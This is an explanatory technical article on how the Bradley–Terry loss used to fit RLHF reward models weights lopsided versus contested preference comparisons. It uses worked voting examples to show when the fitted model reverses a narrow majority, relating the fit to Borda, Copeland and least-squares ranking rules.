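# How the Bradley–Terry likelihood weights near-unanimous comparisons

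## What a reward model fits and what a win rate is

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Language model developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains for qualities, such as helpfulness, that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that became standard. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the trained model's responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its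 responses received high rewards.

A few years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which was better, and trained a network to produce rewards that explained their choices. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main method for preferences that no program can check.

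People judge a limited set of responses (to 33,000 prompts, for Ouyang and colleagues' reward model), and the reward model scores all later responses. So if the people disagreed, how the fit resolved their disagreement affects the trained system.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison records which response someone preferred and no number. To get rewards out of comparisons, one has to assume some link between rewards and choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that a beats b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r gives the form that reward models use:

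P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. The *reward gap* Δ is the difference r(a) − r(b). Only gaps enter the formula, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives one player's chance of winning.

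The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive because reward gaps add along a chain of items, so the odds multiply. If 80% of people prefer a to b (odds of 4 to 1) and 80% prefer b to c, the model has to predict odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for a over c. If only 70% actually prefer a to c, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, and the fitted rewards can only approximate them.

Fitting a reward model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising a loss. For one label the loss is −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when Δ = 0, 0.13 when Δ = 2, and 2.13 when Δ = −2.

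Now suppose n people compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefer a. That share is the *win rate*. Adding up the n losses gives

n × [ −p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ) ].

The labels appear in this expression only through p and n, so it doesn't depend on who gave them or how strongly each person felt. (A tie can count as half a vote each way, as Christiano and colleagues recorded it.) The same holds for a whole dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the total loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted win rates. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and each pair's weight is how often it is compared in the data.

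For a pair taken alone, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals the win rate, σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives the *log-odds*, Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Win rate p | Odds | Reward gap that predicts p exactly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 11 to 9 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 100% | none against | no finite gap |

Each additional percentage point of win rate requires a larger increase in the gap as the win rate approaches 100%. Moving from 55% to 80% requires an extra gap of 1.19, while moving from 95% to 99% requires 1.65. At 100%, every increase in the gap lowers the loss further, so there is no best value. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the same problem in tournaments, where the estimated strength of a player who wins every game grows without limit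 unless the statistician adds a penalty on large values. A comparison is *lopsided*, or near-unanimous, if its win rate is near 0 or 1, and *contested* if its win rate is close to one half.

When the model is fitted to a single pair, the option preferred by the majority always gets the higher reward, because the log-odds are positive whenever p exceeds one half. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes this as a classical fact and distinguishes it from what happens when many such losses are summed. A fitted model can contradict a majority only because other comparisons also affect the same rewards. How strongly each comparison affects them depends on the slope of the loss, which is derived in the next section.

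Most preference datasets do not contain useful win rates. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical dataset compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Every observed win rate is therefore 0% or 100%, and fitting any one pair exactly would require an infinite gap between the two rewards. The goal is to estimate what share of many judges would prefer one response to the other, and a reward model can approximate that share only by pooling labels from similar pairs.

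### Free rewards and rewards computed from features

In its classical use, the Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own *free* reward, which fitting can adjust without changing any other item's reward. This works when there are few items and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public arena that ranks language models by users' votes. It has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average.

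A reward model is in a different position, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. It therefore computes the reward from features of the text. In the default design that Lambert describes, a language model reads the prompt and the response and produces a long vector of numbers, its final hidden state, and one added linear layer turns that vector into the reward. Call the vector φ(y) for a response y, and the weights of the last layer θ. Then

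r(y) = θ · φ(y), and Δ = θ · d, where d = φ(a) − φ(b).

The *difference vector* d lists how the two responses differ on each feature. If the features stay fixed, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors.

Suppose one feature measures how warm an answer's tone is. Two answers to a question about insomnia differ only by one unit of warmth, and 95% of people prefer the warmer one. Two answers to a question about tax differ in the same way, but only 55% prefer the warmer one. With free rewards, the fit could give the insomnia pair a gap of 2.94 and the tax pair a gap of 0.20. With features, both gaps equal the weight on warmth. If the two pairs have equally many labels, the best weight is 1.10, which predicts 75% for both pairs, too low for insomnia and too high for tax. The model still scores the majority's choice higher in both pairs, but each pair's gap now depends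 on the labels for the other.

Training a reward model usually adjusts the features along with the last layer, so Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat the linear model with fixed features as a convenient special case. The mathematics is simplest in this case, but a result proved for it needs a further argument before it applies to a full network.

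### Reversals, majority consistency and Borda scores

A *reversal* occurs when a fitted reward model ranks a pair in the opposite order from most of the people who compared it. For example, 55 of 100 people might prefer a while the model gives b the higher reward.

Some reversals are unavoidable. Suppose a third of people rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Any list of rewards contradicts at least one of those majorities. Features can also force a reversal. If most people had wanted the cooler answer to the tax question, no weight on warmth could have matched both majorities.

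A sensible requirement has to exclude such cases. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, adapt one from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some reward function in the class being fitted agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted one does too. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had shown that fitted models of the Bradley–Terry family do not always follow the majority. According to Ge and colleagues, that result depended heavily on comparing some pairs more often than others. Their own result, for linear rewards, holds when every pair is compared the same number of times.

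The requirement does hold when a single evaluator labels each comparison, which at first appears to describe most real datasets. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency in this setting. Each "majority" is then one person, so every win rate is 0% or 100%. If some reward function agrees with all the labels, multiplying it by an increasingly large constant drives the total loss towards zero, and a function that gets any pair wrong cannot match that. But agreement with the collected labels does not ensure agreement with the majority of the population on a contested pair, where a single label will often come from the minority.

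The *Borda score* of an item is the sum of its win rates against all the other items. If response a beats b in 55% of comparisons and c in 80%, and b beats c in 60%, the scores are 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35 for a, 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 for b, and 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 for c. The score depends on the size of each majority, whereas Copeland's rule ranks items by the number of majority contests they win, so a 55% win counts as much as a 99% win.

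Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if each item's reward can vary freely and the data compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by Borda score. At the best fit, an item's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates, an identity that goes back to Zermelo. An item's predicted total rises with its reward, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. The theorem does not cover rewards computed from shared features. It also assumes that the model is fitted to the original win rates. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which in the same idealised setting turns Borda's rule into Copeland's.

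### Two things a win rate can mean

Suppose 80% of labels favour a over b. One explanation is that both responses have a true quality and annotators sometimes make mistakes when judging it. Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions under which this yields the Bradley–Terry formula: each response has a fixed value, each annotator sees it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under this explanation, the gap of 1.39 estimates how much better a really is, relative to the usual size of the errors.

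The other explanation is that people disagree: four fifths want a, one fifth want b, and nobody is mistaken. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and they outvote the students who need it. In that case, the win rate measures the composition of the user base rather than a quality that all the users are judging.

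The loss depends on the labels only through p and n, so it is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues call both *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input, such as a lapse of attention or the annotator's income. Asking the same person twice would help, because two answers from one person conflict 32% of the time if each person independently picks a with probability 0.8, but never if the population is split into two firm camps. Halpern and colleagues describe results of this kind for linear models. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the distribution of voter types.

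A near-unanimous comparison also means something different under each explanation. If the variation is noise, 99% is evidence of a large difference in quality. If people differ in what they want, 99% shows that dissenters are rare, but the majority may care very little. Annotators sometimes record how much better a response is, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only which response was preferred. Ge and colleagues argue that the noise assumption does not suit AI alignment, where people can differ legitimately in values and priorities. That seems right for many prompts but wrong for some, such as those where annotators judge which of two proofs is correct. Whether the assumption holds also affects whether a reversal is a fault at all, which a later section discusses.

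### The question

A 99% win rate requires a reward gap of 4.60, and a 55% win rate requires 0.20. In a reward model, both gaps depend on the same parameters. Can fitting the 99% comparison move those parameters so far that the model ranks the 55% pair against its majority? If so, how can one find such reversals in a real dataset, when is a reversal an error and when is it a reasonable use of strong evidence, and what happens to it if developers soften or cap the win rates before fitting? Whether the Bradley–Terry likelihood "overweights" near-unanimous comparisons also depends on the standard used. Two natural standards are counting only majorities, which would give the 99% and 55% wins equal weight, and averaging log-odds, which would give the 99% win 23 times as much weight. The likelihood may overweight these comparisons by one standard but not by the other.

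## How hard each comparison pulls, and how a close majority gets reversed

### The pull of one comparison

Training changes the rewards step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the slope of the loss shows how much influence each comparison has. The derivative of ln σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of ln σ(−Δ) is −σ(Δ). For n labels on one pair with win rate p, the slope is therefore

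n × [−p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ)] = n(σ(Δ) − p),

which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one, times the number of labels. When the reward comes from features, Δ = θ · d, and the gradient of the total loss with respect to the weights θ is

Σ n(σ(Δ) − p) d,

with one term for each pair. The *pull* of a comparison is its term with the sign reversed, n(p − σ(Δ)) d, because training moves against the slope. With free rewards, d contains +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest, so a comparison pushes one reward up and the other down by the same amount. Free rewards are the simpler case, and they are enough to produce a reversal.

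At Δ = 0 the model predicts 50% for every pair, and the average net pull per label is |p − ½|, where p is the share of labels that prefer a given response. That is 0.45 for a 95% win and 0.05 for a 55% win, a ratio of nine to one. Each label pulls with strength ½ towards the response it prefers, but most of the labels on the 55% pair cancel. Out of twenty labels, the 95% pair has 19 pulling one way and one pulling the other, a net of 18. The 55% pair has 11 against 9, a net of 2.

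The ratio changes as soon as the gap moves. In this table a positive pull widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

| Reward gap Δ | Predicted win rate | Pull per label at 95% | Pull per label at 55% | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | +0.45 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 55% | +0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 75% | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0 | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4.60 | 99% | −0.04 | −0.44 | 0.01 |

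If both pairs have to share one gap, as the insomnia and tax answers did, their pulls balance at a gap of 1.10. Above that, the contested pair pulls harder. When the gap is far too wide, the pull to narrow it is up to 0.45 per label from a 55% pair, but never more than 0.05 from a 95% pair.

The last column is the second derivative of the loss, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which measures how quickly the pull changes as the gap moves and depends only on the gap. At a perfect fit it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.2475 for a 55% pair and 0.0475 for a 95% pair. Moving the gap by 0.5 from its best value therefore adds roughly 0.031 per label to the loss of the 55% pair and 0.006 to that of the 95% pair. So a lopsided comparison pulls hard while its gap is much too small, but once it fits well, other comparisons can shift its gap with less added loss per label than they could for a close one.

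### The same loss measured in probabilities

Statisticians often say that log loss puts heavy weight on extreme probabilities, which seems to contradict the low curvature at 95%. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) explain the difference with a framework in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. They study *proper scoring rules*, losses for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If q is the forecast and p the true probability, the slope of the expected loss is (q − p)ω(q) for any smooth proper scoring rule, where ω is a weight function that characterises the loss. A small error raises the expected loss by about ½ω(p)(q − p)².

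The weight ω(q) is 1 everywhere for squared error and 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss, which is 4 at 50%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. Under log loss, the penalty for missing a true 95% by two percentage points is therefore about five times the penalty for missing a true 55% by two points. Buja and colleagues infer a "heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates" from log loss's weight function.

The two descriptions agree once both use the same units. The slope of σ at a predicted probability q is q(1 − q), so changing from probabilities to rewards multiplies the slope of the loss by q(1 − q), which cancels ω exactly and leaves q − p. The curvature is multiplied by that factor twice and becomes q(1 − q). Near 95%, a percentage point of error adds a lot to the loss, but it also corresponds to a large change in reward, so each unit of error in reward adds little.

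Their framework also shows which mistakes log loss penalizes most. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of simpler losses, each of which penalizes only predictions on the wrong side of some threshold c, and ω(c) is the weight on that threshold. Only the threshold at ½ determines whether the model ranks a pair with the majority, and log loss gives it less weight than any other. The weighting matters only when the model can't reproduce every win rate, because otherwise its predictions can be on the right side of every threshold at once. Buja and colleagues therefore expect the choice of ω to make the most difference for models with substantial bias, such as linear ones.

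### Twenty voters and three responses

Suppose twenty people rank three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst:

| Ranking | Voters |
| --- | --- |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| A, B, C | 5 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 1 |

Each ranking gives one label for every pair. A beats C with 19 of 20 votes (95%), B beats C with 16 (80%), and B beats A with 11 (55%). The three majorities agree on the order B, A, C, and free rewards can express that order, so pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow it. B is also the first choice of 11 of the 20 voters. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a response a majority winner and lists a separate requirement, majority consistency, that the majority winner be ranked first.

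The Bradley–Terry model cannot match all three win rates at once. Matching the two win rates against C would put A's reward 2.94 above C's and B's 1.39 above C's, which places A 1.56 above B. Matching the win rate between A and B would instead put B 0.20 above A. These two gaps between A and B differ by 1.76, and the fit spreads that discrepancy over the three pairs. With C's reward fixed at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.99 for A and 1.91 for B.

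| Pair | Observed win rate | Exact gap | Fitted gap | Predicted win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over C | 95% | 2.94 | 1.99 | 88% |
| B over C | 80% | 1.39 | 1.91 | 87% |
| B over A | 55% | 0.20 | −0.08 | 48% |

The model predicts that B beats A 48% of the time and scores A highest. This reversal breaks both requirements.

All three predictions miss by the same amount, 7 percentage points. With three items and equal counts, they must, because the pulls on each reward cancel at the best fit. The 95% win pushes A up exactly as hard as the loss to B pushes it down, so at the end of training the near-unanimous comparison pulls no harder than the contested one. Its reward gap is also the furthest from its exact value, falling short by 0.96, while the B–C gap is off by 0.52 and the B–A gap by 0.28. These errors differ because the log-likelihood has less curvature near unanimity, so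 the same miss in probability corresponds to a larger change in the reward gap. The B–A error is the smallest, but it reverses the pair's order because the exact gap is only 0.20.

The reversal is also weak evidence about anything beyond these twenty people, because the recorded votes are only about 2% more probable under the fitted rewards than under the best rewards that tie A with B. If twenty thousand people voted in the same proportions, the fitted rewards would be identical, but the votes would be vastly more probable under them than under the tied rewards.

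### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

The Borda scores of the three responses are:

- A: 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40
- B: 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35
- C: 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25

The fitted order is the same, as the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues requires for free rewards and equal counts. The proof is short.

At the best fit the pulls on item i add up to zero. With equal counts n cancels, which leaves Zermelo's identity, Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ p(i, j), where both sums run over all the other items j. The right-hand side is i's Borda score. Now define a function that adds up σ(x − r(j)) over all the items, including i itself:

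T(x) = Σ σ(x − r(j)).

At x = r(i), item i contributes σ(0) = ½ to this sum, so T(r(i)) equals i's Borda score plus ½. T is the same strictly increasing function for every item, so r(i) > r(k) exactly when i's Borda score is higher than k's.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites two sources for the equivalence of the two orders. One is *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), and the other is by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who point to similar results by Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014). The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues includes a penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(i) to the left side of Zermelo's identity, which still increases with r(i), so the proof still works. With the penalty, the result also covers data for which the unpenalised fit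 has no finite solution. Hamilton and colleagues explain that this happens whenever the items split into two groups and no member of one group ever beats a member of the other. To check the theorem on a fitted model, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on simulated choices among points between 0 and 1, where a hidden coin flip decided how good the points above 0.8 were. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average utilities.

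Stopping the reward model's training early does not change the result in this setting. Suppose all rewards start equal. Whenever A and B have the same reward, the model predicts the same total for both, and the difference between the pulls on them is n times the difference between their Borda scores. A's reward therefore rises above B's at the first step and, if the steps are small, stays higher.

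### What the fit cannot see

When the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fit depends on the data only through each item's total number of wins. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle, in which reversing one win of k over l, one of l over m and one of m over k leaves every item's total the same. In the twenty-voter example, we can reverse two votes in each pair this way. A then beats C with 17 votes instead of 19, B beats C with 18 instead of 16, and A beats B 11 to 9 instead of losing 9 to 11. The totals are still 28, 27 and 5, so the fitted rewards are exactly the same. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore cannot distinguish a population in which 55% prefer B to A from one in which 55% prefer A to B, if the other two win rates offset the change.

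The voters' rankings also show why A comes first. An item's Borda score is the average number of items that voters place below it, so each voter affects the difference between A's and B's scores in proportion to the number of places separating them. The ten BAC voters put B one place ahead and the BCA voter puts it two places ahead, which totals 12 places. The five ABC voters put A one place ahead and the four ACB voters put it two places ahead, which totals 13. A has the higher score, although more voters prefer B, because A's supporters more often place C between the two.

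Now suppose two of the BAC voters switch to BCA. They still prefer B to A. A's win rate over C falls from 95% to 85%, and no majority changes. But A's Borda score drops to 1.30, below B's 1.35, and the new fit gives B 1.59 and A 1.51. (If only one voter switches, A and B tie exactly.) The order of A and B changed because two people changed how they ranked A and C. In voting theory this is a failure of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that the collective order of two options should depend only on how people order those two. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that Borda's rule violates this condition but satisfies a weaker one, which applies only when each voter also keeps the same number of options between the two. The weaker condition doesn't apply here because the two voters who switched moved C between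 B and A.

Two BAC voters could also make the same switch insincerely, reporting that they prefer C to A in order to put B at the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that RLHF annotators in general can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because the fit follows Borda's rule.

Counting places also limits how large a reversed majority can be. Among m items, each voter in the majority ranks their preferred item at least one place ahead of the other, and each voter in the minority ranks the other item at most m − 1 places ahead. A majority with share p can be reversed only if p < (1 − p)(m − 1), which means p < (m − 1)/m. With three responses, no majority above two thirds can be reversed, while with ten, a majority just under 90% can be. This bound assumes that every voter ranks every item and that all pairs count equally.

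### Three rules on the same votes

The two standards for overweighting correspond to ranking rules: counting majorities is Copeland's rule, and averaging log-odds is HodgeRank. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) gives the formulas for both alongside Borda's. HodgeRank finds the rewards whose gaps are closest to the observed log-odds in squared error. When the data are complete and equally weighted, each item's reward is its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which developed the approach, describes its scores as a generalisation of the Borda count to data that record the strength of preferences and may be incomplete or unbalanced.

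On the twenty votes, Copeland's rule gives B two wins, A one and C none. Least squares gives A a reward of 2.36, B 1.97 and C 0, so it predicts that B beats A only 40% of the time. Like the Bradley–Terry fit, it reverses the majority for B over A, but by a wider margin.

| Rule | What a win rate of p adds to an item's score | A 95% win relative to a 55% win | A 99% win relative to a 55% win | Order | A is first if its win rate over C exceeds |
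| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting majorities | the same for any majority | 1 | 1 | B, A, C | never |
| Bradley–Terry (Borda order) | p − ½ | 9 | 9.8 | A, B, C | 90% |
| Least squares on log-odds | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 14.7 | 22.9 | A, B, C | about 86% |

The second row subtracts ½ from each win rate, which lowers every item's score by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. The last column holds B's two win rates fixed.

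The two fitted models divide the discrepancy of 1.76 among the three pairs differently. Least squares gives each pair an equal share of 0.59. The Bradley–Terry fit equalises the errors in probability, which gives 0.96 to the near-unanimous pair and 0.28 to the contested one. The likelihood therefore shifts the contested pair less than averaging log-odds would, but in this case still enough to reverse its majority.

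Extreme win rates affect the Bradley–Terry fit less than one might expect from the gaps they require. Raising A's win rate over C from 95% to 99% increases the exact gap by 1.65 but adds only 0.04 to A's Borda score, the same as a rise from 55% to 59%. The fitted lead of A over B grows from 0.08 to 0.15 under Bradley–Terry, and from 0.39 to 0.94 under least squares. Raising the win rate from 95% to 100% adds only 0.05 to the Borda score and brings the Bradley–Terry lead to 0.17. The lead stays finite because C still sometimes beats B, and B still sometimes beats A.

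Log-odds have no finite value at 100%, so *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* leaves unanimous pairs out of the least-squares problem. If the one BCA voter changed to BAC, A would beat C by 20 to 0 and the pair would drop out. The remaining two comparisons would put B first, so A would lose its lead by gaining a vote over C. This cannot happen with the likelihood, because an additional win can never lower the winner relative to anyone else. Noothigattu and colleagues proved this property, called monotonicity, for a wide class of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

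Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting to majority choices instead of win rates gives Copeland's order. This also follows from the proof above, because each win rate is then 0 or 1, and adding them up counts majority victories.

### Unequal comparison counts

Preference datasets rarely compare every pair equally often. *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample certain responses, such as longer or more controversial ones, and that this changes the voting rule the fit implements. In the proof, each σ(r(i) − r(j)) then has its own weight, so the function T is no longer the same for every item, and the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

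For three items there is an exact test. Force A and B to have equal rewards, and fit the rest. The model then predicts the same win rate over C for both, which is the average of their observed rates over C weighted by the numbers of labels. The remaining pull on A is

[n(AC) × n(BC) / (n(AC) + n(BC))] × (p(AC) − p(BC)) − n(AB) × (p(BA) − ½),

where n(AC) is the number of A–C labels and p(AC) is A's win rate over C. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so a positive value means that the unrestricted fit puts A above B. With twenty labels per pair the value is 10 × 0.15 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.5, a reversal. If people had labelled the A–B pair more than thirty times, with the same 55% result, the value would be negative and B would come first.

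Extra labels on other pairs can reverse a majority that equal label counts would preserve. Suppose B beats A by 12 to 8. With twenty labels per pair, B has the higher Borda score, 1.40 against 1.35, and comes first. With forty labels on each pair involving C, the value is 20 × 0.15 − 20 × 0.10 = 1, and the fit puts A first, against both the majority and the Borda scores.

Noothigattu and colleagues built their example from such counts. Item X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, and Y beats Z by 10 to 1. The majorities give the ranking X, Y, Z, but the Bradley–Terry rewards are 0 for X, 0.316 for Y and −1.256 for Z, so Y ranks first. They start with Y beating Z by slightly more than 1 to 1, where the fitted ranking agrees with every majority, and then add wins for Y. By monotonicity, each new win raises Y relative to every other item, including X, and Y passes X at about four wins. For Bradley–Terry,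 the test above puts the crossing at exactly 4 to 1.

This example does not depend on unequal counts, although Ge and colleagues remark that the earlier result relies heavily on them. At the crossing point, each of the three pairs has five labels. With the final win rates and equal counts, the Borda scores are 1.20 for X and 1.31 for Y, so Y still comes first. Hollender and Kraiczy also find that perfectly uniform comparison data does not guarantee majority consistency for linear rewards.

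How common are reversals with three items? Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority win rates at random between 50% and 100% and found that the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted at least one majority in 16.6% of cases. With equal counts, the Borda order gives the exact figure. Let the majorities support X, Y, Z in that order, and let the *margin* of a win be its win rate minus ½. Y overtakes X exactly when

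margin of Y over Z > 2 × (margin of X over Y) + (margin of X over Z).

In the twenty-voter example, this condition is 0.45 > 2 × 0.05 + 0.30. Similarly, Z overtakes Y when the margin of X over Y exceeds twice the margin of Y over Z plus the margin of X over Z. If win rates are drawn uniformly, each condition holds with probability 1/12, and they cannot both hold, so the total probability is 1/6. Real preference data are not uniform draws, so this figure does not estimate how often reward models reverse majorities. The inequality is more useful because it shows how to construct a reversal, by making one majority narrow and having the loser of that pair beat a third item by much more than the winner does. It also shows that with three items and equal numbers of comparisons per pair, a majority of 75% or more cannot be reversed, even if different people judge each pair.

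Changing the link function, which converts rewards into choice probabilities, would not remove the problem. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, contradicted a majority in 17.8% of the same random datasets. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood violates majority consistency for every link function that is differentiable, strictly increasing and strictly log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards). They describe their counterexamples as a trade-off in which the model fits a strong preference at the expense of a weak majority elsewhere, and do not regard them as pathological. Such a trade-off could affect kidney exchange, an application they discuss. Freedman and colleagues asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, pooled the answers in a single Bradley–Terry fit, and used the resulting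 ranking to set priorities in a kidney exchange algorithm.

With free rewards, a conflict between comparisons also requires a closed loop of compared pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues show that if people compare an item with only one other item, and each wins at least once, the fit reproduces that win rate exactly. In their example, merging two datasets closes a loop. In one dataset, a beats c by 6 to 4 and c beats b by 100 to 1. In the other, a again beats c by 6 to 4, and b beats a by 100 to 1. Neither dataset has a loop on its own, so each fit puts a above c. In the merged data, the two near-unanimous results favor c over b and b over a, and the fit puts c above a, even though a beats c by 12 to 8 in direct comparisons.

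Sun and colleagues describe typical reward-model datasets as ones in which each response appears in a single comparison. These datasets contain no loops, so if each response's reward could be set independently, no comparison could affect the order of any other pair. In a reward model, comparisons conflict because different pairs depend on the same weights. Each comparison's pull on those weights is proportional to both the difference vector d and the error in the predicted win rate.

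## How shared features carry the pull to other prompts

Suppose people compare two answers to each of three unrelated questions, and the answers differ in only two features, warmth and detail. On a question about insomnia, one answer is a unit warmer, and 95% prefer it. On a question about baking bread, one answer is a unit more detailed, and 80% prefer it. On a question about tax, one answer is a unit more detailed but a unit less warm, and 55% prefer it. Written as (warmth, detail), the difference vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

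With weights θ₁ on warmth and θ₂ on detail, the three reward gaps are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₂ − θ₁. These are the same gaps as in the twenty-voter example, with θ₁ as A's reward, θ₂ as B's, and C's fixed at 0. So with equally many labels per pair, the fitted weights are 1.99 and 1.91. The fit gives the more detailed tax answer a 48% chance of being preferred, although the majority prefers it. Weights of 1 and 2 would give gaps of 1, 2 and 1, which match every majority. Pairwise majority consistency therefore fails here too, even though no answer appears in more than one comparison.

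With free rewards, pairs can conflict only if the comparisons form a closed loop, whereas with shared features they can conflict only if one pair's difference vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here, the tax vector equals the bread vector minus the insomnia vector. If no vector is such a sum, some set of weights gives every pair its exact log-odds, and the pairs do not interfere. The vectors cannot all be independent when there are more pairs than features. A small language model's hidden state has a few thousand numbers, and a typical preference dataset has tens of thousands of pairs.

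In a full network, the features also change during training, so the effect of one pair on another is harder to write down, but researchers can estimate it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does so for a reward model trained on the Skywork preference dataset. For each training pair, it estimates how the loss on each part of RM-Bench, a separate test set, would change if that pair had more weight. It then converts these estimates into one weight per training pair and retrains the model to reduce its reliance on surface cues.

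### The length of a difference vector

How strongly one pair affects another depends on d as well as the win rates, because each pair's pull is n(p − σ(Δ))d. Suppose the two insomnia answers differ by ℓ units of warmth instead of one, and 95% still prefer the warmer answer. Per label, this pair pulls θ₁ upwards with strength ℓ(0.95 − σ(ℓθ₁)), while the tax pair pulls it downwards with strength 0.55 − σ(θ₂ − θ₁). These strengths are equal at the best fit, so the prediction for the tax pair is below 55% by exactly the insomnia pair's remaining pull.

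| Length ℓ | Pull at zero weights | Warmth weight that predicts 95% exactly | Fitted warmth weight | Pull at the best fit | Prediction for the tax pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 29.4 | 1.63 | 0.041 | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 5.89 | 2.32 | 0.095 | 45.5% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 1.99 | 0.071 | 47.9% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.019 | 53.1% |
| 2.48 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 | 55.0% |
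| 5 | 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.055 | 60.5% |

The fit reverses the tax majority when ℓ is between about 0.13 and 1.36, and the prediction is lowest when ℓ is just under 0.5. A shorter vector (smaller ℓ) needs a larger weight to produce the same gap, so the insomnia pair keeps pulling for longer, but each label's pull is also weaker. At ℓ = 0.1, an exact fit would need a warmth weight of 29.4, but the pull never exceeds 0.045 at any positive weight, so it cannot push the tax prediction below 50.5%.

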